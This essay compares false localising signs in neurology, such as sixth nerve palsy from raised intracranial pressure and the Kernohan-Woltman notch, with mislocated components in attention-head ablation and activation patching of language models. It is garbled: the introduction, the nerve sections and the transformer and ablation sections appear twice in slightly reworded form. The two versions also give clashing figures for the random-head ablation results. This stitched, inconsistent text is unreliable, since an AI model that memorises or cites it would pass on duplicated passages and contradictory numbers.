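# False Localising Signs in Neurology and Mislocated Components in Neural Network Ablation

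## Inferring where something is from what damage does

A false localising sign is a neurological sign whose cause lies somewhere other than the place the sign normally indicates. The idea goes back to 1904, when James Collier compared examinations of patients with brain tumours with their later post-mortems and found that some of the signs had pointed to the wrong place. Research on neural networks has a similar problem. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their behaviour, often disable or overwrite one part of a network and watch what changes. If a behaviour fails, they tend to conclude that the part was responsible for it. Sometimes this conclusion is a mislocation, meaning that the part was not responsible in the sense they intended.

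*Unilateral Abducens Nerve Palsy in Increased Intracranial Pressure Caused by Brain Neoplasm* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2007) describes a 45-year-old woman who began to see double while driving. Her right eye had lost about 90% of its outward movement, which is controlled by a single nerve running along the base of the skull on the right side. A scan showed a tumour 52 millimetres long at the front of the head, just left of the midline. Surgeons removed it, and one day later her eye moved normally.

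Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one word of a text to another. When they set the output of one early head, L1H29, to zero, accuracy fell by 81 percentage points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on general benchmarks. Someone who had tested only mathematics might well have called L1H29 a mathematics head. On word problems, the damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one set of programming exercises, it returned the same function, a test for prime numbers, whatever the question. Bair and colleagues concluded that heads of this kind support something that coherent text needs in general, and they left these heads off their lists of mathematics heads.

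### Signs and places in the nervous system

When neurologists examine patients, they rely on the rule that a given sign indicates disease at a given place or along a given pathway. Larner (2003), in *False localising signs*, calls this clinicoanatomical correlation. The rule works because the nervous system is wired in much the same way from person to person. If a muscle served by one nerve fails, the lesion (damage caused by disease or by an experimenter) should lie somewhere along that nerve, in the cells it grows from, or in the muscle itself.

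One sign is rarely enough to locate a lesion, so the examiner also tests neighbouring functions, and those the patient has kept matter as much as those the patient has lost. Samsudin, Manokaran and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Localisation Based on History and Clinical Examination*, work through the case of foot drop, in which a patient cannot lift the front of the foot. Often the lesion is in the common peroneal nerve, where it crosses the bone just below the outside of the knee, but it may instead be in L5, a nerve root in the lower back. To tell these apart, the examiner asks the patient to turn the sole inward. A different nerve supplies the muscle for that movement, so a lesion at the knee leaves the movement intact, whereas a lesion of the L5 root weakens it. A weak calf suggests a lesion of the sciatic nerve, higher up the leg. If the hip and knee also bend weakly, and the muscles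 are stiff and the reflexes brisk, the lesion is probably in the brain or spinal cord. If the toes point down while the patient turns the foot inward, the calf muscle can help with the movement, and the examiner may put the lesion in the wrong place.

For the woman with double vision, the rule points to the sixth cranial nerve, or abducens. The cranial nerves are twelve pairs of nerves that leave the brain directly rather than through the spinal cord. Most attach to the brain stem, which connects the large upper part of the brain to the spinal cord and consists, from top to bottom, of the midbrain, the pons and the medulla. The abducens starts in the pons. According to *Vascular Loop Syndrome As the Etiology of Abducens Nerve Palsy*, it leaves the brain stem where the pons meets the medulla, runs up and forward through the fluid around the brain, crosses a ridge of the temporal bone inside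 a fibrous sheath that anchors it, and passes through a large vein-filled space to the eye socket. There it serves one muscle, which turns the eye outward, and *Isolated Sixth Nerve Palsy* notes that it has no other function. A lesion anywhere on the route therefore has much the same effect on the eye. By the rule, a right eye that cannot turn outward should mean disease on the right, somewhere between the pons and the socket, but in this patient both the side and the region were wrong.

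The tumour can be even further from the affected nerve. In *Spinal Myxopapillary Ependymoma Presenting With Isolated Intracranial Hypertension*, Oke, Nnamani and colleagues (2025) report a woman of 21 whose sixth nerves had both failed. Her tumour was in the lower back, at the first two lumbar vertebrae, but she had none of the leg weakness or numbness that a tumour there usually causes. Her symptoms, too, resolved after surgery. Both women had raised pressure inside the skull, which can disable the sixth nerve even when the tumour is far away. Their recoveries are good evidence that the tumours caused their symptoms, though they don't show exactly how the pressure affected the nerves.

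The tentorium and the corticospinal tract also come up repeatedly in accounts of misleading signs. The tentorium is a stiff fold of the brain's outer membrane that forms a shelf across the back of the skull. The cerebral hemispheres lie above it and the cerebellum below, and the brain stem passes through a notch at its front. The corticospinal tract is the bundle of fibres that carries commands for voluntary movement from the surface of the brain through the brain stem to the spinal cord. Most of its fibres cross to the other side at the bottom of the medulla, so a lesion above the crossing weakens the opposite side of the body. A neurologist who finds a weak left arm and leg therefore looks first at the right half of the brain. The tract passes close to the edge of the tentorium, and a swelling that pushes the brain against that edge can make this rule fail as well.

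### The parts of a transformer

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, as nearly all large language models are. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, called the residual stream. This vector begins as a code for the token, and each layer of the network computes further vectors and adds them on. By the last layer the stream is a plain sum:

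final stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

A component is any part of a neural network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes for a given input).

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each token. The closer the query at one token matches the key at another, the more weight that other token gets, and the head's result is the weighted average of the values. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) writes this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors and softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. A matrix called the output projection then converts the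 results of all the heads in a layer into one addition to the stream. Because this step is linear, the addition is exactly the sum of one piece per head, which makes it easier to define what removing one head means. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out this sum.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in each layer processes each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, and the block multiplies that neuron's fixed vector by this number and adds the result to the stream.

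Before a block takes the stream as input, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. Llama models divide it by its root mean square, while GPT-2, an older family, subtracts the average first. This step complicates the sum above, because removing one large addition to the stream makes every remaining addition a bigger share of what the later layers receive, even though the components behind those additions have not changed.

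The network turns the final stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", this could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The difference equals the natural logarithm of Rome's probability divided by Paris's, so a difference of 2 means Rome is about 7.4 times as probable as Paris. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

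Accuracy is a less sensitive measure, because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model gets 99.5% of a simple copying task right and 0% of an arithmetic task. No ablation could lower its accuracy on arithmetic, and an ablation could make it much less confident on copying without changing any of its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

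### Ablation

To ablate a component is to replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure the change in behaviour. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect as

Δ(M, A) = P(M∖A) − P(M)

where M is the intact model, A the component, M∖A the model with A replaced, and P a measure of performance. Li and Janson use loss for P, a number that grows as predictions get worse, so damage makes Δ positive. If P is accuracy or the logit difference, damage makes Δ negative. Bair and colleagues and Huang define their effects the other way round, intact minus ablated, which is easy to miss when comparing figures.

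Michel and colleagues introduced the ablation of single heads in 2019, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). They tested the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, and found that most made little difference. Later work has focused on the exceptions. Bair and colleagues state the usual inference, that a drop in accuracy indicates the head did some of the computation for the task. Some of their own results support it well. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for a drop of about 35 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the top five mathematics heads lowers the GSM8K score by about 41 points and scores on general benchmarks by only 1 point. Earlier work on how models do arithmetic had identified the same two heads, one of which attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.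 The heads are necessary but not sufficient, since the model did badly when Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and removed most of the others.

A large drop alone is weaker evidence. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing one suspected head cut a model's GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%, while zeroing each of three randomly chosen early heads lowered it by 1.2, −1.8 and 45.4 points. The paper draws no conclusion from the experiment, which seems to us only partly right. Three draws are too few to estimate how common such heads are, but the 45.4-point drop is enough to show that a large drop need not be unique to the suspected head.

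## Inferring where something is from what damage does

A false localising sign is a neurological sign whose cause lies somewhere other than the place the sign normally indicates. The idea goes back to James Collier, who compared examinations of patients with brain tumours with the later post-mortem findings and reported in 1904 that some of the signs had suggested the wrong place (Larner, 2003, *False localising signs*). Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained neural network produces its behaviour, have a similar problem. They often disable or overwrite one part of the network and watch what changes. If a behaviour fails, they tend to conclude that the part was responsible. Sometimes it was not responsible in the sense they meant, and the result is a mislocation.

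*Unilateral Abducens Nerve Palsy in Increased Intracranial Pressure Caused by Brain Neoplasm* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2007) describes a 45-year-old woman who began to see double while driving. Her right eye had lost about 90% of its outward movement. A single nerve, which runs along the base of the skull on the right side, drives that movement. The scan showed a tumour 52 millimetres long on the left side of the front of the head, close to the midline. Surgeons removed the tumour, and one day later her eye moved normally.

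In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one word of a text to another. When they set the output of one early head, L1H29, to zero, accuracy fell by 81 percentage points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on general benchmarks. Someone who had tested only mathematics might well have called L1H29 a mathematics head. On word problems, the damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On one set of programming exercises, it returned the same function, a test for prime numbers, whatever the question. Bair and colleagues suggest that heads of this kind support something coherent text needs in general, and they left these heads off their lists of mathematics heads.

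### Signs and places in the nervous system

Neurologists examine patients using the rule that a given sign indicates disease at a given place or along a given pathway, which Larner calls clinicoanatomical correlation. The rule works because the nervous system is wired in much the same way from one person to the next. If a muscle served by a single nerve fails, the lesion (damage caused by disease or by an experimenter) should lie somewhere along that nerve, in the cells it grows from, or in the muscle.

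One sign rarely settles where a lesion is, so the examiner also tests neighbouring functions. Samsudin, Manokaran and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Localisation Based on History and Clinical Examination*, work through foot drop, in which a patient cannot lift the front of the foot. The lesion is often in the common peroneal nerve, where it crosses the bone just below the outside of the knee, but it may instead be in L5, a nerve root in the lower back. To tell these apart, the examiner asks the patient to turn the sole inward. A different nerve supplies the muscle for that movement, so a lesion at the knee spares the movement, whereas a lesion of the L5 root weakens it. Preserved functions are therefore as informative here as lost ones. A weak calf suggests a lesion of the sciatic nerve, higher up the leg. If the hip and knee also bend weakly, and the muscles are stiff and the reflexes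 brisk, the lesion is probably in the brain or spinal cord. If the toes point down while the patient turns the foot, the calf muscle can help, and the examiner may put the lesion in the wrong place.

The cranial nerves are twelve pairs of nerves that leave the brain directly rather than through the spinal cord. Most attach to the brain stem, the stalk between the large upper part of the brain and the spinal cord, whose parts from top to bottom are the midbrain, the pons and the medulla. The sixth cranial nerve, or abducens, starts in the pons. *Vascular Loop Syndrome As the Etiology of Abducens Nerve Palsy* traces its route out of the brain stem where the pons meets the medulla, up and forward through the fluid around the brain, over a ridge of the temporal bone inside a fibrous sheath that anchors it, and through a large venous channel to the eye socket. There it controls one muscle, which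 is its only function according to *Isolated Sixth Nerve Palsy*, so a lesion anywhere on the route has much the same effect on the eye. By the rule, a right eye that cannot turn outward should mean disease on the right, somewhere between the pons and the socket, but for the woman with double vision both the side and the region were wrong.

The tumour can be even further from the nerve it affects. *Spinal Myxopapillary Ependymoma Presenting With Isolated Intracranial Hypertension* (Oke, Nnamani and colleagues, 2025) reports a 21-year-old woman in whom both sixth nerves had failed. Her tumour was in the lower back, at the first two lumbar vertebrae, but she had none of the leg weakness or numbness that a tumour there usually causes. Her symptoms also resolved after surgery. Both women had raised pressure inside the skull, which can disable the sixth nerve far from the tumour. Their recoveries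 are good evidence that the tumours caused their symptoms, though they don't show exactly how the pressure affected the nerves.

Accounts of misleading signs also often involve the tentorium and the corticospinal tract. The tentorium is a stiff fold of the brain's outer membrane that spans the back of the skull like a shelf. The cerebral hemispheres lie above it and the cerebellum below, and the brain stem passes through a notch at its front. The corticospinal tract is the bundle of fibres that carries commands for voluntary movement from the surface of the brain through the brain stem to the spinal cord. Most of its fibres cross to the other side at the bottom of the medulla, so a lesion above the crossing weakens the opposite side of the body. A neurologist who finds a weak left arm and leg therefore looks first at the right half of the brain. The tract passes close to the edge of the tentorium,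 and a swelling that pushes the brain stem against that edge can make this rule fail as well.

### The parts of a transformer

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, as nearly all large language models are. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, called the residual stream. This vector begins as a code for the token, and each layer of the network computes further vectors and adds them on. By the last layer the stream is a plain sum:

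final stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

A component is any part of a neural network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes for a given input).

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each token. The closer the query at one token matches the key at another, the more weight that other token gets, and the head's result is the weighted average of the values. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) writes this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors and softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. A matrix called the output projection then converts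 the results of all the heads in a layer into one addition to the stream. This step is linear, so the addition splits exactly into one piece per head, and without that split it would be hard to define what removing one head means. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the addition as this sum.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block in each layer processes each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, and the block multiplies that neuron's fixed vector by the number and adds the result to the stream.

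Before a block takes the stream as input, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. Llama models divide it by its root mean square; the older GPT-2 models subtract the average first. This step complicates the sum above, because removing one large addition to the stream makes every remaining addition a bigger share of what the later layers receive, even though the components that produced those additions have not changed.

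The network turns the final stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", this could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 makes Rome about 7.4 times as probable as Paris. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

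Accuracy is a blunter measure, because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a simple copying task, where it gets 99.5% right, and an arithmetic task, where it gets 0%. No ablation could lower the arithmetic score, and an ablation could make the model much less confident at copying without changing a single answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can rise or fall on both tasks.

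### Ablation

To ablate a component is to replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure the change in behaviour. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect as

Δ(M, A) = P(M∖A) − P(M)

where M is the intact model, A the component, M∖A the model with A replaced, and P a measure of performance. Li and Janson use loss for P, a number that grows as predictions get worse, so damage makes Δ positive. If P is accuracy or the logit difference, damage makes Δ negative. Bair and colleagues and Huang define their effects the other way round, intact minus ablated, which is easy to miss when comparing figures.

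Michel and colleagues introduced the ablation of single heads in 2019, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). They tested the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, and found that removing most of them made little difference. Researchers have since been more interested in the exceptions. Bair and colleagues infer, as is usual, that a head did some of the computation for a task if removing it lowers accuracy. Some of their own results support this well. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for a drop of about 35 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the top five mathematics heads lowers the GSM8K score by about 41 points but general benchmark scores by only 1 point. Nikankin and colleagues, studying arithmetic in the same model, had already identified L16H21 and L15H13, one of which attends mainly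 to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The heads are necessary but not sufficient, because the model did badly when Bair and colleagues kept a task's heads and removed most of the others.

A large drop alone is weaker evidence. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing one suspected head cut a model's GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. Zeroing three randomly chosen early heads, one at a time, changed accuracy by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. The paper draws no conclusion from so small a test, and three heads are too few to show how common such large drops are. But the 45.4-point drop shows that a large effect need not be unique to the suspected head.

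The formula doesn't specify what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on another input drawn at random. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the same terms, resampling keeps the average and replaces the deviation with another input's. Suppose a neuron's output averages 10 and always lies between 9 and 11. All the information it carries about the input is in the variation within that range. Mean ablation changes its output by at most 1, while zero ablation changes it by at least 9, to a value the later layers never normally receive. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret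 activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

An experimenter can also insert the right value at the wrong point. Huang found this error while auditing an existing program, which zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. By that stage the output projection has mixed the heads, so the slice contains contributions from every head. The correct intervention zeroes the head's slice before the projection. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

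Even a correct ablation affects much more than the ablated component. Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so they all receive altered input. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* describes a variant that blocks part of this spread. The experimenter records every head's attention weights in an intact run, then holds those weights fixed while ablating the target head in a second run. The two versions gave similar results in that work, but they may not in other experiments.

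### Activation patching

A prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" is written in English, names a landmark, and calls for a location. Ablating a component harms the model's performance if the component matters for any of these properties. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another input, and the choice of inputs determines what the experiment can locate.

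Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the procedure with two landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component has something to do with the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate components that handle language. The procedure will not detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the answer depends on it.

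*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls such a patch a hard intervention, meaning that it puts a constant in place of the rule that normally computes a variable. Zero and mean ablation are also hard interventions and differ only in where the constant comes from.

Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted one, which does not. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and inserts an activation from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, researchers take the activation to be sufficient to restore it. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted run. If the behaviour breaks, they take the original activation to be necessary. Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. If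 the raw differences are −4 and 4, a denoising patch that brings the difference to 2 has recovered 75% of the behaviour.

The two directions of patching, restoring components and corrupting them, can reveal different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that both feed a third, C, which alone connects to the output. Suppose C needs both inputs. Restoring only A or only B does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, so only C shows an effect. Corrupting any one of the three breaks the behaviour, so the experimenter finds them all. If C needs only one of its inputs, restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back, but corrupting either does nothing, because the other still works. Real transformers can contain both arrangements, so an experimenter who patches in only one direction may miss components that the other would find.

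## How pressure and traction inside the skull disable distant nerves

A tumour at the front of the head can disable a distant sixth nerve partly because the adult skull is rigid. Brain, blood and cerebrospinal fluid (the clear fluid in and around the brain) fill it almost completely, so a growing tumour or a bleed must displace some of them. At first some fluid and venous blood leave the skull, and the pressure hardly rises. Once little more can leave, the pressure climbs steeply and the brain begins to move.

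Stiff folds of membrane divide the inside of the skull, so the brain can move in only a few directions. A mass in one hemisphere pushes the brain sideways across the midline. It may also force the inner edge of the temporal lobe, the part of the hemisphere behind the temple, down through the notch in the tentorium. Pressure from above can push the brain stem down, and the lowest parts of the cerebellum may descend through the foramen magnum, the opening where the brain stem meets the spinal cord. Doctors call these movements herniation. A nerve or tract that runs between a moving part and a fixed one may stretch, kink, or press against bone or membrane. If it stops conducting, the patient develops a sign of damage to that nerve or tract, which may be on the other side of the head from the mass.

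### How often the signs appear

Collier (1904), in *The False Localising Signs of Intracranial Tumour*, gave the first count. Larner reports that Collier followed 161 consecutive patients with tumours to post-mortem and found false localising signs in 20, or 12.4%. Most of the 20 had tumours above the tentorium. Twelve had a sixth nerve palsy, which is weakness or paralysis of the muscle the nerve serves. The rate is probably higher than a neurologist would see today, since all these patients had died and many of the tumours must have been large. Collier already thought the signs were becoming rarer because doctors were diagnosing tumours earlier.

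Raised pressure inside the skull can disable the sixth nerve even without a tumour. Larner also reports Round and Keane's review of 101 patients with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises without a mass or any other identifiable cause. Fourteen had a sixth nerve palsy, which affected one eye in 11 patients and both eyes in three. Most of these palsies were one-sided even though the pressure is presumably much the same on both sides, so the side of a sixth nerve palsy is poor evidence about the side of the disease.

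### Why the sixth nerve fails so easily

Eugene Wolff, an anatomist of the eye, called the sixth nerve "the weakling of the cranial contents" in 1928. This weakness was traditionally attributed to the nerve's length, on the assumption that a long route through the skull makes a nerve easier to stretch. Radiopaedia, an online reference for radiologists, still says the sixth nerve has the longest course of any cranial nerve through the subarachnoid space, the fluid-filled space around the brain.

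Measurements don't support the idea that the sixth nerve is vulnerable because of its length. Neurosurgical Atlas' *Abducens Nerve* puts the average length of that stretch at 15.8 millimetres, with a range of 12.8 to 19.1. The fourth (trochlear) nerve has a longer route because it starts at the back of the midbrain and winds round to the front. Hanson and colleagues (2004) measured both nerves at the autopsies of 26 children and found the sixth only about a third as long as the fourth at every age. If length made a nerve vulnerable, raised pressure should injure the fourth more often than the sixth. But *Unveiling the vulnerability of the human abducens nerve*, a comparative study of human and animal skulls that discusses these measurements, notes that raised pressure rarely injures the fourth.

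Doctors may well miss some fourth nerve palsies, but they would have to miss a great many for these to be as common as sixth nerve palsies. The signs are subtle, and Larner cites a suggestion that they go unnoticed when the third or sixth nerve has also failed. Collier, however, saw no fourth nerve palsies in his series and denied that he could have overlooked any, because they cause such distressing double vision.

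Simple mechanics also suggests that length does not make a nerve more vulnerable, because, other things being equal, the same movement stretches a short nerve proportionally more than a long one. If the brain stem moves 2 millimetres away from the point where a nerve is fixed to the skull, a 16-millimetre nerve has to lengthen by 12.5%, but a 48-millimetre nerve by only about 4%. These figures are only illustrative, since real nerves are neither straight nor taut.

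Many anatomists have looked instead at where the nerve crosses the petrous bone, the dense wedge of the temporal bone that houses the inner ear. The nerve bends by roughly 90 degrees at the tip of this wedge. Nearby it passes under a small ligament, through a gap called Dorello's canal, where fibrous strands tie its sheath to the ligament and the bone. Primo Dorello argued in 1905 that anything narrowing this space could easily compress the nerve. He was thinking of inflammation spreading from the middle ear, so in those patients the palsy would have indicated nearly the right place. The palsy is a false localising sign only if the compression has a distant cause.

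Collier rejected both stretching along a long course and compression at the petrous bone. He reasoned that a mass pushing the brain stem backwards would pull the sixth nerve along its length, because that nerve leaves the brain stem straight forwards, whereas the other cranial nerves leave it obliquely or sideways. This fits tumours better than idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which involves no mass. Larner likewise finds distortion of the brain stem a less compelling explanation for fifth and seventh nerve signs in patients who have only raised pressure.

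Hanson and colleagues proposed that herniation stretches the sixth nerve, because the brain stem descends while the strands in Dorello's canal hold the nerve in place further forward. The nerve may then die where it enters the canal. Stretching may also explain the sixth nerve palsies that follow a *fall* in pressure, since a brain stem that has lost some of its supporting fluid can sag. Direct pressure on the nerve would not predict those palsies. The nerve cannot have died in the woman with the frontal tumour, because her eye moved normally a day after surgery. It must have stopped conducting while remaining largely intact.

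*Unveiling the vulnerability of the human abducens nerve* compares the nerve across species, using dissections of 40 adult human half-skull bases, human fetuses and a range of other mammals. In mice and rats the nerve runs along an almost flat skull base and does not pass through Dorello's canal. The human skull base bends sharply, and the nerve bends with it. Vets seldom see the sixth nerve fail when the pressure in an animal's skull changes, and when it does fail, the third nerve has usually failed too. The comparison favours bends and fixation over length as the explanation for the human nerve's vulnerability, but only modestly, because records of nerve injuries in animals are sparse and humans differ from mice and rats in many other ways that could matter, including brain size and upright posture.

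Others, beginning with the neurosurgeon Harvey Cushing in 1910, have blamed arteries that constrict the nerve and cut off its blood supply. Several of these causes may act in the same patient, and Larner thinks this is likely for false localising signs in general. The best-supported explanation now seems to be that the nerve is held at Dorello's canal while the brain stem moves, and the weakest seems to be the nerve's length alone.

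### A wide pupil on the wrong side

The third cranial (oculomotor) nerve leaves the midbrain close to the edge of the tentorium. It moves the eye in most directions, raises the upper lid and narrows the pupil. When a mass forces the temporal lobe over this edge, the lobe presses on the third nerve on the same side. The fibres that narrow the pupil lie near the surface of the nerve, so a wide pupil that does not react to light is often the earliest sign.

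If the lobe moves further, it presses on the cerebral peduncle on that side. The peduncles are thick stalks at the front of the midbrain, one on each side, and each carries a corticospinal tract that has not yet crossed. Beucler's *Kernohan-Woltman Notch* describes the usual result as a wide pupil on the side of the mass and weakness on the opposite side of the body.

Neurosurgeons rely heavily on the pupils to tell which side a mass is on, but Larner cites patients in whom the pupil opposite the mass widened while the one on the same side stayed normal. The opposite third nerve can also fail completely before the nearer one is affected. Neurologists traditionally thought that the edge of the tentorium compressed the nerve. Raised pressure may instead kink the nerve over the clivus, the sloping bone in front of the brain stem. The brain stem may also buckle as it descends, because ligaments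 hold the top of the spinal cord in place. However, buckling should produce other brain stem signs early on, and their absence is a reason to doubt that it occurs.

A third nerve palsy can also mislead when an unrelated structure presses on the nerve. Saito, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) describe a 59-year-old woman with a ruptured aneurysm (a burst bulge in an artery wall) on the right side. Aneurysms at that site often press on the neighbouring third nerve, so doctors use the palsy to confirm which aneurysm has bled. But her left third nerve had failed, because another artery was compressing it well away from the aneurysm. Herniation is therefore not the only possible cause when the palsy and the disease are on opposite sides.

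### Weakness on the same side as the mass

Sideways movement of the brain can also reverse the side of the weakness. James Kernohan and Henry Woltman described the mechanism in 1929, after examining the brains of patients who had died with tumours. A mass on the right pushes the midbrain to the left until the left peduncle meets the edge of the tentorium, which is stiff enough to notch the softer tissue. The pressure, perhaps along with reduced blood supply, stops the left corticospinal tract from working properly. Because the tract crosses lower down, the right arm and leg become weak, as they would if the disease were in the left half of the brain.

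*A case of Kernohan-Woltman notch phenomenon caused by an epidural hematoma* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2022) describes one patient's course from the first scan to recovery. The man had injured the right side of his head. A CT scan showed bruising of the frontal lobe and a right epidural haematoma, a pool of blood between the skull and the outer membrane of the brain. The brain's midline had shifted left, the fluid spaces at its base had disappeared, and the edge of the tentorium had notched the left side of the midbrain. Surgeons opened the skull and removed the blood. Afterwards the man had persistent weakness on his right side.

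Lin and colleagues saw him two years after the injury, when he was 29. He was fully alert and both pupils reacted briskly. Strength on his right side was 2 out of 5, so he could move those limbs only when they did not have to work against gravity. The reflexes on that side were brisk, and his big toe turned up when the examiner stroked the sole. Both signs suggest damage to the corticospinal tract. The examiners found no sign of damage to the right hemisphere, where the haematoma and the bruise had been. An MRI then showed a small lesion in the left peduncle.

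Lin and colleagues also used a PET scan to measure how much of a sugar-like tracer each peduncle took up. The average was 7.74 on the left and 5.87 on the right, which they regard as confirming the notch. This seems weaker evidence than the rest, because the averages come from three randomly placed measurements on each side in one man, and higher uptake could reflect inflammation or scarring without showing how well the tract conducts. It is more convincing that the early CT scan, the later MRI scan and the examination all indicate the same place.

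Surgeons then fitted a shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain, and the man began rehabilitation. Fifty months after the injury, his strength had reached 4 out of 5 and he could walk unaided, although his right limbs were still stiff. Because he had both treatments, the case cannot show how much of the improvement came from the shunt, the rehabilitation, or slow natural recovery of the tract.

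Other patients have recovered much faster. *Kernohan–Woltman notch phenomenon in patient with subdural hematoma and ipsilateral hemiparesis* (Murhega, Ghislain and colleagues, 2023) describes a 52-year-old man with a subdural haematoma (blood beneath the brain's outer membrane). The blood, the wide pupil and the weakness were all on the right. Surgeons drained 300 millilitres through two small holes, and the weakness had gone when he woke.

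The difference may depend on whether the tentorium has only dented the peduncle or has damaged its tissue. Laaidi, Hmada and colleagues (2022), in *Kernohan Woltman notch phenomenon caused by subdural chronic hematoma*, gathered 12 published cases, including their own, and concluded that patients recovered more slowly if the peduncle looked abnormally bright on MRI. Their table gives some support. Among patients whose later strength is recorded, two of the three with this change recovered gradually over about three months, and the third still had some weakness after surgery. Two of the three without it recovered completely at or soon after surgery, and the third improved significantly. The man treated by Lin and colleagues, who had a visible lesion and a recovery lasting years, also fits the pattern. But there are very few patients, and the table seems to list one 62-year-old man twice, with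 recovery in 25 days in one row and two days in the other.

### How sure the diagnosis of a notch is

Weakness on the same side as a mass has other possible causes. Between 75% and 90% of corticospinal fibres normally cross in the medulla, but in a few people far fewer cross, or none. A mass in the right hemisphere of such a person could weaken the right side directly, without any notch. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient* (Tataranu, 2025) compares these explanations for a 43-year-old woman with a right-sided tumour about five centimetres across and mild weakness in her right arm and leg. Both limbs were about equally weak, which fits pressure on the peduncle, where the fibres for the whole side run close together. Pressure on the surface of the brain tends to weaken one limb more than the other. Scans also showed a narrowed fluid space beside the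 left peduncle. Tataranu preferred the notch for these reasons, and thought diaschisis (a loss of function in regions connected to a damaged one) unlikely, largely because the weakness had worsened slowly over four months.

Three weeks after surgeons removed the tumour, the weakness had gone. The recovery shows that the tumour caused the weakness, but the patient would also have recovered if the tumour had been pressing on an uncrossed tract. Tractography, a type of MRI that traces bundles of fibres, could have shown whether the tract crossed. Tataranu's hospital could not do it at the time, and the patient, by then well, declined to have it elsewhere.

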